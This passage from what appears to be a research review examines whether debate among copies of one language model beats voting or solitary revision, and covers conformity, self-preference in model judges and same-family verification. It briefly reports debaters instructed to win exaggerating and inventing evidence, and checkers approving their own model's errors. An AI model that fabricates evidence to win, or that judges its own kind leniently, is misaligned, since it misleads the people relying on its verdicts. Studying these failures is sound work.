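Small technical faults can change the outcome of comparisons this close. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a debate's transcript grows with every round. In the first version of the experiment, transcripts from some models that reason at length filled the available space, so the copies returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. As a result, debate appeared to score 1.8 points lower on average than a vote using the same amount of compute. When Ferreira and colleagues gave the models more space, the gap shrank to less than 0.1 points. An apparent advantage for debate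 on the hardest questions also disappeared once they stopped cutting the voters' answers short.

### Ten copies, with and without peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested copies that revise alone, which Ferreira and colleagues did not. They ran groups of ten copies for three rounds, including the first answers, and took a vote at the end. In the debates, each copy read the answers of the other nine. In the reflection control it saw only its own previous answer, and in a third condition it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with larger and more unusual ones, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

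| | Single answer | Debate | Irrelevant messages | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama 3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

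Copies that revised alone did better than debating copies in every row, although the differences for Llama could be chance. Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer, but so did revising alone, and accuracy rose even further when the copies read about unrelated problems. On the same questions, Ministral scored 17 points lower with irrelevant messages than when revising alone, and 28 points lower with real debate, so more than half of the damage may have come from the extra text in the prompt.

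Most rows rest on only 100 questions, which the experimenters ran three times. When they raised the temperature for Qwen on the MMLU questions, debate scored 61.7% and solitary revision 60.0%. Debate's 6-point disadvantage vanished, mainly because the copies working alone did worse. The results suggest that debate brought these models no dependable benefit while using two to three times as many tokens, but they are not enough to conclude that it is generally harmful. A single Qwen copy with more room to write and an instruction to check its work scored 66.7% on the MMLU questions with about 600 tokens per question, compared with 60.7% for the debate with about 17,400.

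Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the failures with three measures, and their most striking numbers need some care.

One study reports conformity of up to 85.5%, defined as the probability that a copy abandons its own reasoning to adopt the most common answer among its peers in the previous round. But the measure counts every copy whose answer matches that one, including copies that never changed their answers. The 85.5% comes from Qwen on the MMLU questions, where on average 87.2% of the copies already agreed before any exchange. With another model, the measure reached 97.4% in a round in which only 2.2% of copies changed their answers. A better sign of peer influence is how much more the copies agreed after debating than after revising alone. For Llama on GSM-Hard, an average of 68% of copies gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 47% after solitary revision. For Qwen, the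 averages were 84% and 73%.

The second measure, the vulnerability rate, is the share of right answers that copies replace with wrong ones in the next round. It reached 70.0% for Ministral on GSM-Hard and lay between 7% and 21% in the other five combinations of model and question set. Debate made little difference to Qwen on GSM-Hard, where its copies lost 6.9% of their right answers when they debated and 6.2% when they worked alone. Debate did hurt Ministral, however. In 100 cases, its copies solved a problem by revising alone but failed in debate. In 56 of these, most of the ten copies had been right before the debate began, so a majority vote at that point would have given the right answer.

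The remaining measure, the oracle gap, compares how often at least one copy is right at the end with how often the group's vote is right. Ministral's final answers on GSM-Hard included a right one for 53.0% of the questions, but the vote was right for only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. This gap does not show that debate caused right answers to lose the vote. For Llama on the MMLU questions, the gap was 24 points after debate and 42 after solitary revision. Copies that keep disagreeing are more likely to include one that is right, sometimes by luck when there are only four options.

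The design also made it hard for argument to help. The copies wrote their first reasoning in at most four lines, and the program passed on no more than 140 tokens of it. The instructions warned each copy that its peers might be wrong, so these copies were not simply treating one another as advisers, as those in Choi and colleagues' experiments may have done, but they had few steps to check. In the Lyon experiment, students who saw only their neighbours' answers learned almost nothing from them, and a four-line summary provides more than a bare answer but less than a full argument.

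### More agreement than accuracy

Batra and colleagues let the copies write at greater length. Each group had three copies of one model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1-8B or Google's Gemma-4-E4B), which answered questions about knowledge, moral values and safety. After answering once, the copies either debated for three rounds or, in the reflection control, revised alone for three rounds. When comparing whole groups, Batra and colleagues left out questions that had numerical answers or lacked an agreed reference answer.

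Debate beat a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points with Qwen (89.2% against 88.0%) and by the same margin with Gemma. Llama's gain of half a point could be due to chance. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as matched for compute, but it counted only the three first answers, while each debate produced twelve. A vote among twelve independent answers might have removed debate's advantage. The main comparison includes only questions on which every copy's answer was readable. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, so counting them as errors would have raised debate's lead to about three points.

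Debate's clearest effect was to make the copies agree unanimously on a wrong answer more often than solitary revision did, by 3.1 percentage points with Qwen, 3.6 with Gemma and 7.4 with Llama. On knowledge questions, Llama's rate of wrong unanimity doubled, from 11.0% to 22.9%, and its majority was right less often after the debate than in the first vote (71.6% against 75.7%). But its accuracy on safety questions rose from 73.9% to 78.1%. On the moral and safety questions, a "wrong" answer is one that differs from a label assigned by the experimenters or an earlier dataset, so it may not be an error in the same sense as a wrong answer to a knowledge question.

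Since accuracy changed so little, many of these debates must have turned a split group with a wrong majority into one that agreed unanimously on the wrong answer. This doesn't affect the score, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses disagreement among copies as a sign that an answer needs checking, because the copies no longer disagree when they are wrong.

Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates on 600 of the questions. On contested questions, the three copies counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after debating, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of solitary revision. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that revised alone, so the low number of effective voters mostly reflects agreement, whether on right or wrong answers.

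### When the copies disagree at first

According to the argumentative theory, discussion should help on contested questions. Batra and colleagues looked at questions on which two copies gave one answer and the third gave another. Three rounds of debate made these groups unanimous two to three times as often as solitary revision did. In 73% to 83% of the groups that became unanimous, the agreed answer was the initial majority answer.

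If copies with the right answer tended to persuade the others, we would expect lone dissenters to prevail more often in the groups that ended up right. With Qwen, the first majority prevailed equally often in the groups that ended right and those that ended wrong (76% in both). Gemma's figures were nearly equal, at 82% and 84%. Llama's were 64% and 80%, so its groups changed majority more often when they ended right.

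For a rough estimate of the effect on accuracy, suppose that 100 groups begin with a 2–1 split and become unanimous, 60 on the right answer and 40 on a wrong one. (With Qwen, 40% of the contested questions ended in wrong unanimity after twelve rounds, though that figure comes from only about 45 groups.) If the first majority lost in 24% of the groups that ended right and 24% of those that ended wrong, about 14 groups overturned a wrong majority and reached the right answer, and at most 10 abandoned a right one. Debate would then get four or five more of the 100 contested questions right than a vote on the first answers. Contested questions are a minority, so we should expect an overall gain of about one percentage point. On these numbers, a lone right copy wins at least about a third of the time. By comparison, the Swiss students who had solved the Paul and Linda puzzle on their own won every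 time, even when everyone else in their group disagreed with them.

One reason may be that the copies hardly argue. In the twelve-round debates, 90% of Qwen's groups, 88% of Gemma's and 70% of Llama's did not change their answers after the first exchange. Most copies had therefore settled on their answers before they could complete Mercier and Landemore's feedback loop. Many of these groups had agreed from the start, but Ferreira and colleagues also found that in groups of different models, nearly all the benefit of debate came with the first exchange.

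When most of the first answers were wrong, debate ended with all copies agreeing on the same mistake 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama when copies revised alone. Ferreira and colleagues report a more hopeful result, with debates among copies overturning 42.9% of wrong first majorities. But their study had no control in which copies revised alone, so some copies might have corrected themselves without debate. Both studies' figures also combine questions that one copy answered correctly at the start with questions that none did.

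### When every copy starts wrong

Du and colleagues presented debates in which every copy started with a wrong answer as evidence that debate does more than spread an answer one copy already has. Bertalanič and Fortuna's data allow a rough test of this claim, although they did not present the data that way.

Before the first exchange, at least one of Qwen's ten copies was right on 39.7% of the GSM-Hard problems, which leaves 60.3% on which all ten were wrong. The groups nevertheless ended up right on 58.8% of all problems after debate. So on at least 19% of the problems, a group in which nobody had been right reached the right answer, and that is nearly a third of the all-wrong starts. This looks like strong support for Du and colleagues. But the copies that revised alone ended up right on 61.0%, so they escaped from at least 21% of the problems in the same way. The copies needed another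 attempt, and it made no visible difference whether they had company. (Only the first prompt limited them to four lines of working, which may be why the second attempt helped so much.)

Most of these problems were not shared blind spots. On average, only 58% of Qwen's copies agreed on an answer to a GSM-Hard problem before the debate, so many of the mistakes were probably scattered slips in calculation. The MMLU questions come closer to blind spots, since 87% of the copies agreed at the start, and on about a quarter of the questions none of the ten was right. After the debates, the share of questions with at least one right copy fell from 75.3% to 74.3%, so the debates lost at least as many right answers as they found. Among copies that revised alone, the share rose to 87.7%, which means that some copy found the right option on at least half of the questions that all ten had got wrong. Part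 of this gain must be luck, because a copy that wavers among four options will sometimes pick the right one. A single right copy among ten also can't win a vote. Still, the gain suggests a problem with debate that is separate from bad judgement, because reading nine peers who agree seems to stop copies from trying other answers.

### The favourable results

A few direct comparisons favour debate. *MADIAVE* (2025) describes a system for working out product attributes that a listing does not state. It reports that two copies of GPT-4o debating for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote among ten separate answers and 85.7% for a single answer. Debate's lead was larger in some harder categories, such as home goods. But when the same ten calls to the model went to groups of three to five copies, accuracy fell to between 85.2% and 86.8%, about the same as the vote.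 Debate also uses somewhat more compute than voting for the same number of calls, because debaters read more text. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a study of open-weight models with matched budgets, found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because its many wins and losses nearly cancelled out.

Batra and colleagues report one much larger gain for debate, 15 points over the vote, for Qwen on questions that need reasoning within an academic discipline. Debate brought no gain or a loss on other kinds of question. Part of the 15 points may come from first answers that the scoring program could not read. When every answer was readable, Qwen gained only 1.1 points on knowledge questions as a whole, and the disciplinary questions make up more than a third of that category. A large gain on disciplinary questions would fit the theory if it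 held up, because they often have answers that one copy can demonstrate to another.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed reply to the critics. Chen and colleagues accept that the usual forms of debate often lose to simpler methods, but they blame the goals set in the debaters' instructions. Debaters told to win exaggerate and invent evidence, while those told to reach a consensus drop useful disagreements. Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative debate in which each model quotes its evidence, looks for weaknesses in its own case, adds what the other has missed and concedes points that are correct. A judge then reads the exchange and decides.

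Chen and colleagues support this with a model of a judge who weighs messages perfectly. If both debaters care only about winning, there is always an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater gains by changing alone) in which the judge learns nothing from their messages. If both want to agree, the judge never hears the objections they drop. If both want to supply information about the right answer, the judge can only benefit. This last result follows almost directly from how the paper defines a collaborative debater. Researchers can instruct a language model to behave like one, but they need experiments to find out whether it does.

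In their main experiments, pairs of models judged whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The results were scored with F2, which combines the share of mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that were real, and gives more weight to the first. Over ten repetitions, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1-70B scored 83.5 in collaborative debate and 82.1 in consensus debate, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 81.0. Collaborative debate also scored higher than a vote among one model's answers that used the same number of tokens, and higher than a vote among both models' answers, even when that vote used 28 calls.

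The improvement is small, though, and F2 is lenient toward false alarms. If 60% of the answers contained mistakes, a checker that flagged every answer would score 88. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, the same pair beat the better single model by 1.4 points in the main comparison. With a much weaker partner, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse in collaborative debate than alone. On school mathematics, collaborative debate did not improve on voting by the better model. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, collaborative debate solved six and voting solved four.

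Chen and colleagues' debaters were different models, which is a more serious limitation for applying the results to copies. Their program also skips the debate whenever the two first answers agree, much like Mercier and Landemore's preliminary poll. This saves money and avoids pointless agreement, but it leaves every shared mistake uncorrected, and copies share more mistakes than different models do. On the contested cases, consensus debate, the form closest to Du and colleagues', settled on an answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. Better instructions may help copies use the disagreements they have, but copies that agree would still have nothing to discuss.

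### From small models to leading ones

Most of the models in these experiments are small by current standards, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because the strongest ones answer almost every question in the usual test sets correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. That is a good reason, but the experiments don't show whether debate helps leading models on the much harder questions they still get wrong.

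In the one direct test of model size, debate still did worse than solitary revision when the model was larger. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the GSM-Hard experiment with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights, using 100 problems. Single answers were right 51.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% when ten copies revised alone and 58.6% when they debated. By the last round, 96.5% of the debating copies agreed on average, and no group changed its answer between the second and third rounds.

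They also tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched on, which makes it more like most leading models. This produced the most encouraging result for copies. On the difficult MMLU questions, a vote among the ten first answers was right 86% of the time, solitary revision 87% and debate 90%. At least one copy started with the right answer on 93% of the questions, so debate would have gained seven points over the first vote if the right answer had always spread and no copy had found a new one. It gained four points, which is a net gain of only four questions out of 100, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it. The vote also counted only ten answers, a third as many as the debate generated.

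On GSM-Hard, the same model had much less to gain from debate. A vote on the first answers was right on 73% of the problems, and at least one copy was right on 75%. Choosing the right answer whenever a copy had it would have added only two points, and the debate scored one point lower than the vote. If the remaining errors of stronger models are as repetitive as measurements of single models suggest, a debate will have few right answers to spread on more of their questions. Developers can check this with little computation before running a debate, by sampling a model several times on questions with known answers and comparing how often the vote is right with how often at least one copy is.

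## How well a model judges its own argument, a copy's and another model's

Right answers spread only slightly better than wrong ones in debates among copies of one model. One possible reason is that language models judge others' arguments no more strictly than their own, whereas people, according to the argumentative theory, are stricter with others' arguments. Researchers can test this explanation in a single model by showing it a piece of reasoning and varying its content or apparent author.

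### What a peer's message does to a copy

Batra and colleagues examined the points in their debates at which a copy changed its answer. At each point, the copy had read the question, its own previous answer and its peers' messages, and would normally have written out its reasoning before answering again. They made it answer immediately instead. If this answer matched the new answer it gave in the debate, they counted the change as fixed before the reasoning began. They did the same with copies that had changed their answers while revising alone.

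In other experiments, they altered the messages and measured how the copy's preference between its own answer and the peer's shifted. They report these shifts in logits. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by about 2.7.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes already fixed, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Changes already fixed, revising alone | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
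| Effect of labelling a text as the copy's own | 0.75 logits | 1.09 logits | 1.30 logits |
| Effect of a strong rather than a poor track record | 0.56 logits | 0.88 logits | 1.91 logits |
| Effect of calling the peer a professor | 0.08 logits | 0.01 logits | 0.79 logits |

The first two rows show that the critique a copy writes is often poor evidence of how it reached its answer. They don't establish that the copies give in to their peers and then make up reasons. A model processes every word it reads, so it may evaluate an argument while reading it, much as a person can see that the argument about Paul and Linda is right before saying anything. The early choice is easy to disturb. When the experimenters inserted reasoning that Qwen had written about a different question, the difference between debate and solitary revision shrank from 43 points to less than 5. A neutral sentence repeated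 to the same length had almost no effect.

To find out what in a message persuades, Batra and colleagues removed either the peer's reasoning or its final answer. With Qwen, the bare answer shifted the preference by 0.59 logits and the reasoning alone by 1.31. The urn model, in which a copy adds one ball per answer whatever the reasoning, is therefore too simple for these models. (The reasoning usually gives away the answer even without its last line, so the two effects aren't fully separate.)

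The label also affected how much a response influenced the copy's answer. The experimenters swapped the copy's own previous response with a peer's, so that each text carried the other's label. The text labelled as the copy's own gained 0.75 to 1.30 logits, which multiplies the odds of its answer by about two to four. Moving a text to another place in the prompt had little effect.

The effect of track record looks more like what Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance. Describing the peer as reliable on similar questions had more influence than describing its status, and a peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description. Relying on track record is sensible, but it can't help much among copies, because they all have the same one.

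These experiments measure how far a preference moves, but not whether it moves towards the right answer. A model that is persuaded only by sound reasoning, and so is a good listener in Mercier and Sperber's sense, could produce the same numbers as one that is persuaded by any fluent reasoning.

### The same mistake under two labels

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct a mistake more readily when someone else seems to have made it. Chat programs mark each piece of text as coming from the user or the model. Tsui put the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", in either the user's message or the model's own reply, then let the model continue.

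Tsui measures how much less often a model gets to the right answer when an error is in its own reply than when the error is in the user's message. If a model succeeds in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 28% when it is its own, the gap is 65%, because 28 is 35% of 80. The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025. Tsui calls this a self-correction blind spot, but it is quite different from a shared blind spot, because the model can correct the error when it appears in the user's message.

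This resembles the human experiment on disguised arguments, in which more than half of the people who missed the swap rejected their own reasoning. But participants in that experiment had produced the arguments themselves, whereas Tsui's errors came from elsewhere. Many were easy for the model to spot because it would never have made them, as when a model that would always answer 2 is shown the answer 3.

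Tsui also tested the models on mathematical and factual errors they had made themselves. Presenting these errors in a user's message helped the models catch only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The comparison with people is still not exact, because participants in the human experiment had another answer to defend and sometimes rejected valid arguments.

A model can miss an error because it is lenient towards text it takes to be its own, or because it lacks the knowledge or skill to see the error. Labelling the text as someone else's can remove the leniency, but it doesn't help a model that can't see the error. Tsui's two experiments suggest that leniency is large when a model has the knowledge to see the error, but that models mostly lack that knowledge when the mistake is their own. The second conclusion needs some caution, because a model that misses an error in a user's message might have caught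 it with more thought.

Simple changes can reduce a model's leniency toward its own errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training, because the example answers many models learn from almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Further training of Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 texts, many containing such corrections, reduced its gap by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no gap, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

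Tsui suggests that systems of several agents may partly correct a model's leniency toward its own output, because each agent reads the others' output as someone else's text. That is probably true of older models that don't reason at length. But most leading models now do, and they no longer have this leniency, so debate can't do much for them in this respect.

### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

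Copies in a debate usually see their own earlier answers next to their peers'. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how seeing its earlier answer affects a model. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, told it how often that model was right, and asked for a final answer. In half of the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx".

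Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. The difference disappeared when the experimenters said that the visible answer came from a different model. But Gemma was not just copying what it saw. In an easier task, where Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, the experimenters sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one, and it abandoned the wrong answer about three quarters of the time.

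This is a form of myside bias, and on the argumentative theory a moderate amount of it should do no harm in a group. But Gemma also gave far too much weight to disagreement. If it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, then by Bayes' theorem the odds on its answer fall from 4 to 1 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1. It should still prefer its own answer, with 63% confidence. Yet when Gemma could not see its first answer, it usually switched unless its initial confidence had been above 96%. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, Gemma had to be at least 77% confident before it usually kept its answer.

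The model followed opposing advice, given without reasons, 39% of the time when it could see its own answer and 85% of the time when that answer was hidden. The two biases therefore partly cancel out in a debate, but neither depends on the quality of an argument.

When a model has a side to defend, arguing can make it more confident. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate government policies against identical copies of themselves. Each debater gave three speeches and, after each one, privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, although two opponents' chances must add up to 100%. In a second set of debates, the experimenters told the models that their chance was exactly 50%. Their average estimate started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%.

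Part of the rise may come from timing. Each debater estimated its chance of winning after writing a speech but before reading its opponent's speech from the same round, so its latest points were always unanswered. Still, it should have allowed for the speech its opponent was writing. The debaters were also estimating whether they would win with an assigned side, which is different from believing that side was right. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters were similarly overconfident, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average. Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict overconfident speakers, but it is harder to reconcile with listeners who become surer of their case after hearing objections to it.

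### Self-preference without a label

Hiding the author's name would be an easy remedy if models were lenient only because of the label. If they also favour their own work when it is unlabelled, they would still favour a copy's work, because it looks just like their own.

Several research groups have reported that models acting as judges favour their own answers, even when those answers are worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of this happens because a model that answered a question badly is also likely to judge other answers to it badly, regardless of who wrote them. They therefore measured how often a judge preferred its own inferior answer to a better one, then repeated the test with an inferior answer from another model in place of the judge's own.

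On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1-8B chose its own worse answers with an average probability of 39%, and other models' worse answers with about 32%. Only the 7-point difference is evidence of self-preference. Gemma 2-9B had a difference of 23 points, and some small Qwen models had none. When Roytburg and colleagues re-examined earlier findings and counted only this difference, about half were no longer statistically significant.

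Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task that removed differences in writing style. Each model picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200, and all ten models rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections after the analysis controlled for the selections' quality and excluded two judges whose ratings on each criterion fell mostly on two adjacent scores. With labels, selections marked as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and those marked as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

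No choice of story elements is right or wrong, so this experiment can't show whether a judge overlooks its own mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with known answers, and reports that stronger models make fewer errors but are more inclined than weaker ones to favour their own answer when it is wrong. It also reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduces this bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps.

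A model may favour its own wrong answer for reasons other than having written it. If it answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem because it finds that answer convincing, it will probably find it convincing again as a judge. It will be just as convinced when a copy gives the same answer, even if the answer is correctly labelled as somebody else's.

### Checkers from the same family and from others

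If shared beliefs are the problem, a different model should be a better critic than a copy. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of questions. They compared how the models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as a Llama checking a smaller Llama), and answers from models in other families.

Their main measure is the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers that the checker accepts. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 73% are right, a gain of 13 points. If the checker had instead accepted 36 of the wrong answers, 54 of the 90 accepted answers would be right, or 60%, which is no gain. A checker that accepts nearly everything therefore adds little accuracy, even if it rarely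 rejects a right answer.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from checking those of models in the same family, and most from checking those of models in other families. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers from itself or its family. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

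Checking models from other families brought larger gains partly because of how Lu and colleagues averaged their results. A strong model that checks itself has few errors to remove, while the other families include many weaker solvers that make more errors. This can't fully explain the difference, because the other models in a large model's own family are mostly weaker too, and checking them still brought smaller gains than checking other families.

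Another reason strong models gain little from checking their own solutions, according to Lu and colleagues, is that they have already checked them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The mistakes that remain have therefore often survived one check by the same model. This fits the small gap that Tsui found in reasoning models, and it suggests that a copy acting as critic often repeats checks the first model has already made.

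The best-controlled comparison is in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Six fairly small open models answered questions about medical images, and each model then checked the wrong answers of all six. The checkers started afresh and weren't told which model had written an answer, so a model checking its own answer was in the same position as a copy. The analysis adjusted for how readily each checker accepted answers and how plausible each model's errors were. For all six models, the odds of accepting their own errors were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for errors by other models.

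In a smaller sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right ones. So they have some general preference for answers like their own, and it is stronger when their own answers are wrong. The answers had no labels, so changing labels could not have removed either effect.

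The consequences were worse when a model used its own verdicts to revise its answers over five rounds. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and the model had approved them, while at most 6% ended up right. Medical images may be especially hard, since the same kind of checker accepted fewer errors on other kinds of images.

Tan and colleagues tried to detect errors in Qwen2.5-7B's answers with a small classifier that also used a second model's internal activity. Among second models of the same size, a Llama model helped more than a Qwen model. A larger Qwen model also helped more than a smaller one, so size matters as well as family.

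The evidence on leading models is thinner. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently produced, and had models review them. A fresh copy of the same model did about as well as GPT-5.4. Together, one review from each model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by copies of the original model, which suggests that the two models overlook different errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one from each model. Song also warns that some records of the same-model reviews can't be verified. And as in Tsui's experiment, planted errors are an easy test for a copy because they are not the mistakes the model itself tends to make.

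### When checking is easier than solving

There is a good argument that a model should be able to criticise answers better than it produces them, whoever wrote them. Solving a Sudoku requires searching through many ways of filling the grid, but checking a finished one only requires looking for repeated numbers. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains, anyone who can check answers can also find them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so checking saves the work of searching. (Whether some clever method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, which is still open.) Similarly, in the bat-and-ball problem, adding up the two prices is enough to rule out 10 cents.

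The results of Lu and colleagues fit this argument. Checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school and competition mathematics than on questions of general or scientific knowledge. A model needs much the same knowledge to check an answer about who won a prize as to give one. Lu and colleagues also cite multiplying two matrices as a case where checking offers no shortcut. A shortcut does exist, which is to multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and compare the results, but it helps only if the checker uses it.

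*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from harder mathematics. Three models solved open-ended problems and then checked their own solutions step by step, while human experts judged both the steps and the checks. The models' checks were consistently right more often than their steps were. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so these models did better than blind approval. This is weaker evidence of skill at checking when most of the steps are wrong, because a model that rejected every step would then also do better than blind approval.

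Knowledge questions may offer a different, smaller advantage. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the gap between checking and finding a solution from the gap between recognising and recalling a fact. People often recognise a name they could not have recalled unprompted. If language models can do the same, a copy that only occasionally recalls the right name may be able to convince copies that would never have produced it. But one of them has to mention the name first, which hardly ever happens when the copies share a blind spot.

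In many fields, a checker has no exact test and must rely on judgment. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting answers with such a checker raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that they are correct. A copy's judgment is weaker still because it comes from the same weights as the answer, so a copy that checks the answer by solving the problem again may repeat the error. When Jin and colleagues asked models to answer medical questions again without showing them their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it.

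Jin and colleagues found a partial remedy that uses only copies. If a second attempt at a question gives a different answer, one copy identifies the smallest visible difference between the two answers, such as whether a shadow lies on the left or the right of the image. Another copy looks for just that feature, without knowing either answer, and its report decides whether the first answer stands. In a trial, this overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. A narrow question about the image can therefore expose an error that a general request to check the answer misses. But the two attempts usually agree, and then the procedure can't begin.

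## Giving copies different roles or evidence, and mixing models

Copies that all start with the same wrong answer have nothing to argue about, however well they judge arguments. To try to create disagreement, a developer can easily give the copies different instructions or evidence, or replace some of them with other models. Producing useful disagreement is harder, because at least one participant must have the right answer, or part of it, and be able to show the others why it is right.

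### A direct test of the argumentative theory

*Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Bath, tests Mercier and Sperber's theory directly on language models. Pecher attributes the inconsistent results of earlier debate experiments to their design. Most researchers use copies of one model and encourage them to cooperate, while the theory calls for different opinions and hard criticism.

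In Pecher's debates, four models each answer a multiple-choice question from TruthfulQA. Each then criticises the other three answers and revises its own in light of the criticism it received. Pecher instructs the critics to point out errors but doesn't ask whether they agree. The debate lasts four rounds, and Pecher tracks each model's score instead of taking a vote.

In one experiment, Pecher had four copies of the same model answer 50 questions. He ran it with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Large, which has 675 billion weights. None of the groups improved, and the two smaller models tended to get worse. He also gave 100 questions to a mixed group of Mistral Large, two models with 30 billion weights (Nemotron Nano 3 and Qwen3 Coder) and one with 3 billion (Ministral 3). Its members' scores rose overall and moved closer together. Pecher concludes that models need different opinions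 to find the truth by debating, and that something much like Mercier and Sperber's mechanism is at work.

Two controls support part of this conclusion. In the first, a sham debate, each critic criticised a random subject instead of the answer. The larger models' scores hardly changed, and the smaller models' scores fluctuated and declined. In the second, the models revised alone, and their scores stayed almost constant. The content of the criticism must therefore have mattered, because neither the longer prompt nor the extra attempts explain why the mixed group improved.

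But the criticism often contained the answer. On a question about when to watch out for vampires, Nemotron first chose the full moon. Qwen3 Coder replied that the correct answer was option D, that vampires aren't real, and Mistral Large called D the only factually correct option. Ministral objected that D was misleading. Nemotron switched to D, but we can't tell whether it switched because of the reasons or just copied its peers' answer. In another control, Pecher told the models to ignore all criticism and repeat their earlier answers. Nemotron still improved until it matched Qwen3 Coder. Pecher suggests that it was "cheating" by picking up stronger models' beliefs.

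A mixed group could improve simply because its weaker members adopt the best member's answers, whereas a group of copies could not improve this way. Suppose one member is right on 80% of questions and the other three on 60%, so the average is 65%. If the three weaker members adopt the best member's answers, the average rises to 80%, even though no member has judged an argument and the group does no better than its best member did alone. Four copies of the best model would start at 80%, with no more accurate member whose answers they could adopt.

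A stronger test is therefore whether the group does better than its best member. The evidence on this is mixed. Qwen3 Coder overtook the much larger Mistral Large during the debates, which suggests it was doing more than copying. But on the ten questions whose transcripts Pecher read closely, Mistral Large got one or two fewer right in every round of debate than when it revised alone, while the other models gained. Pecher counts 18 more correct answers in debate than in solitary revision, though the figures in his table add up to 16, and two of those came before any criticism.

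Pecher also found that when a critic supported the right answer, the model's next answer was right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% when the critic supported a wrong one. This could be because good arguments are more persuasive, or because some questions are easy for both the critic and the model.

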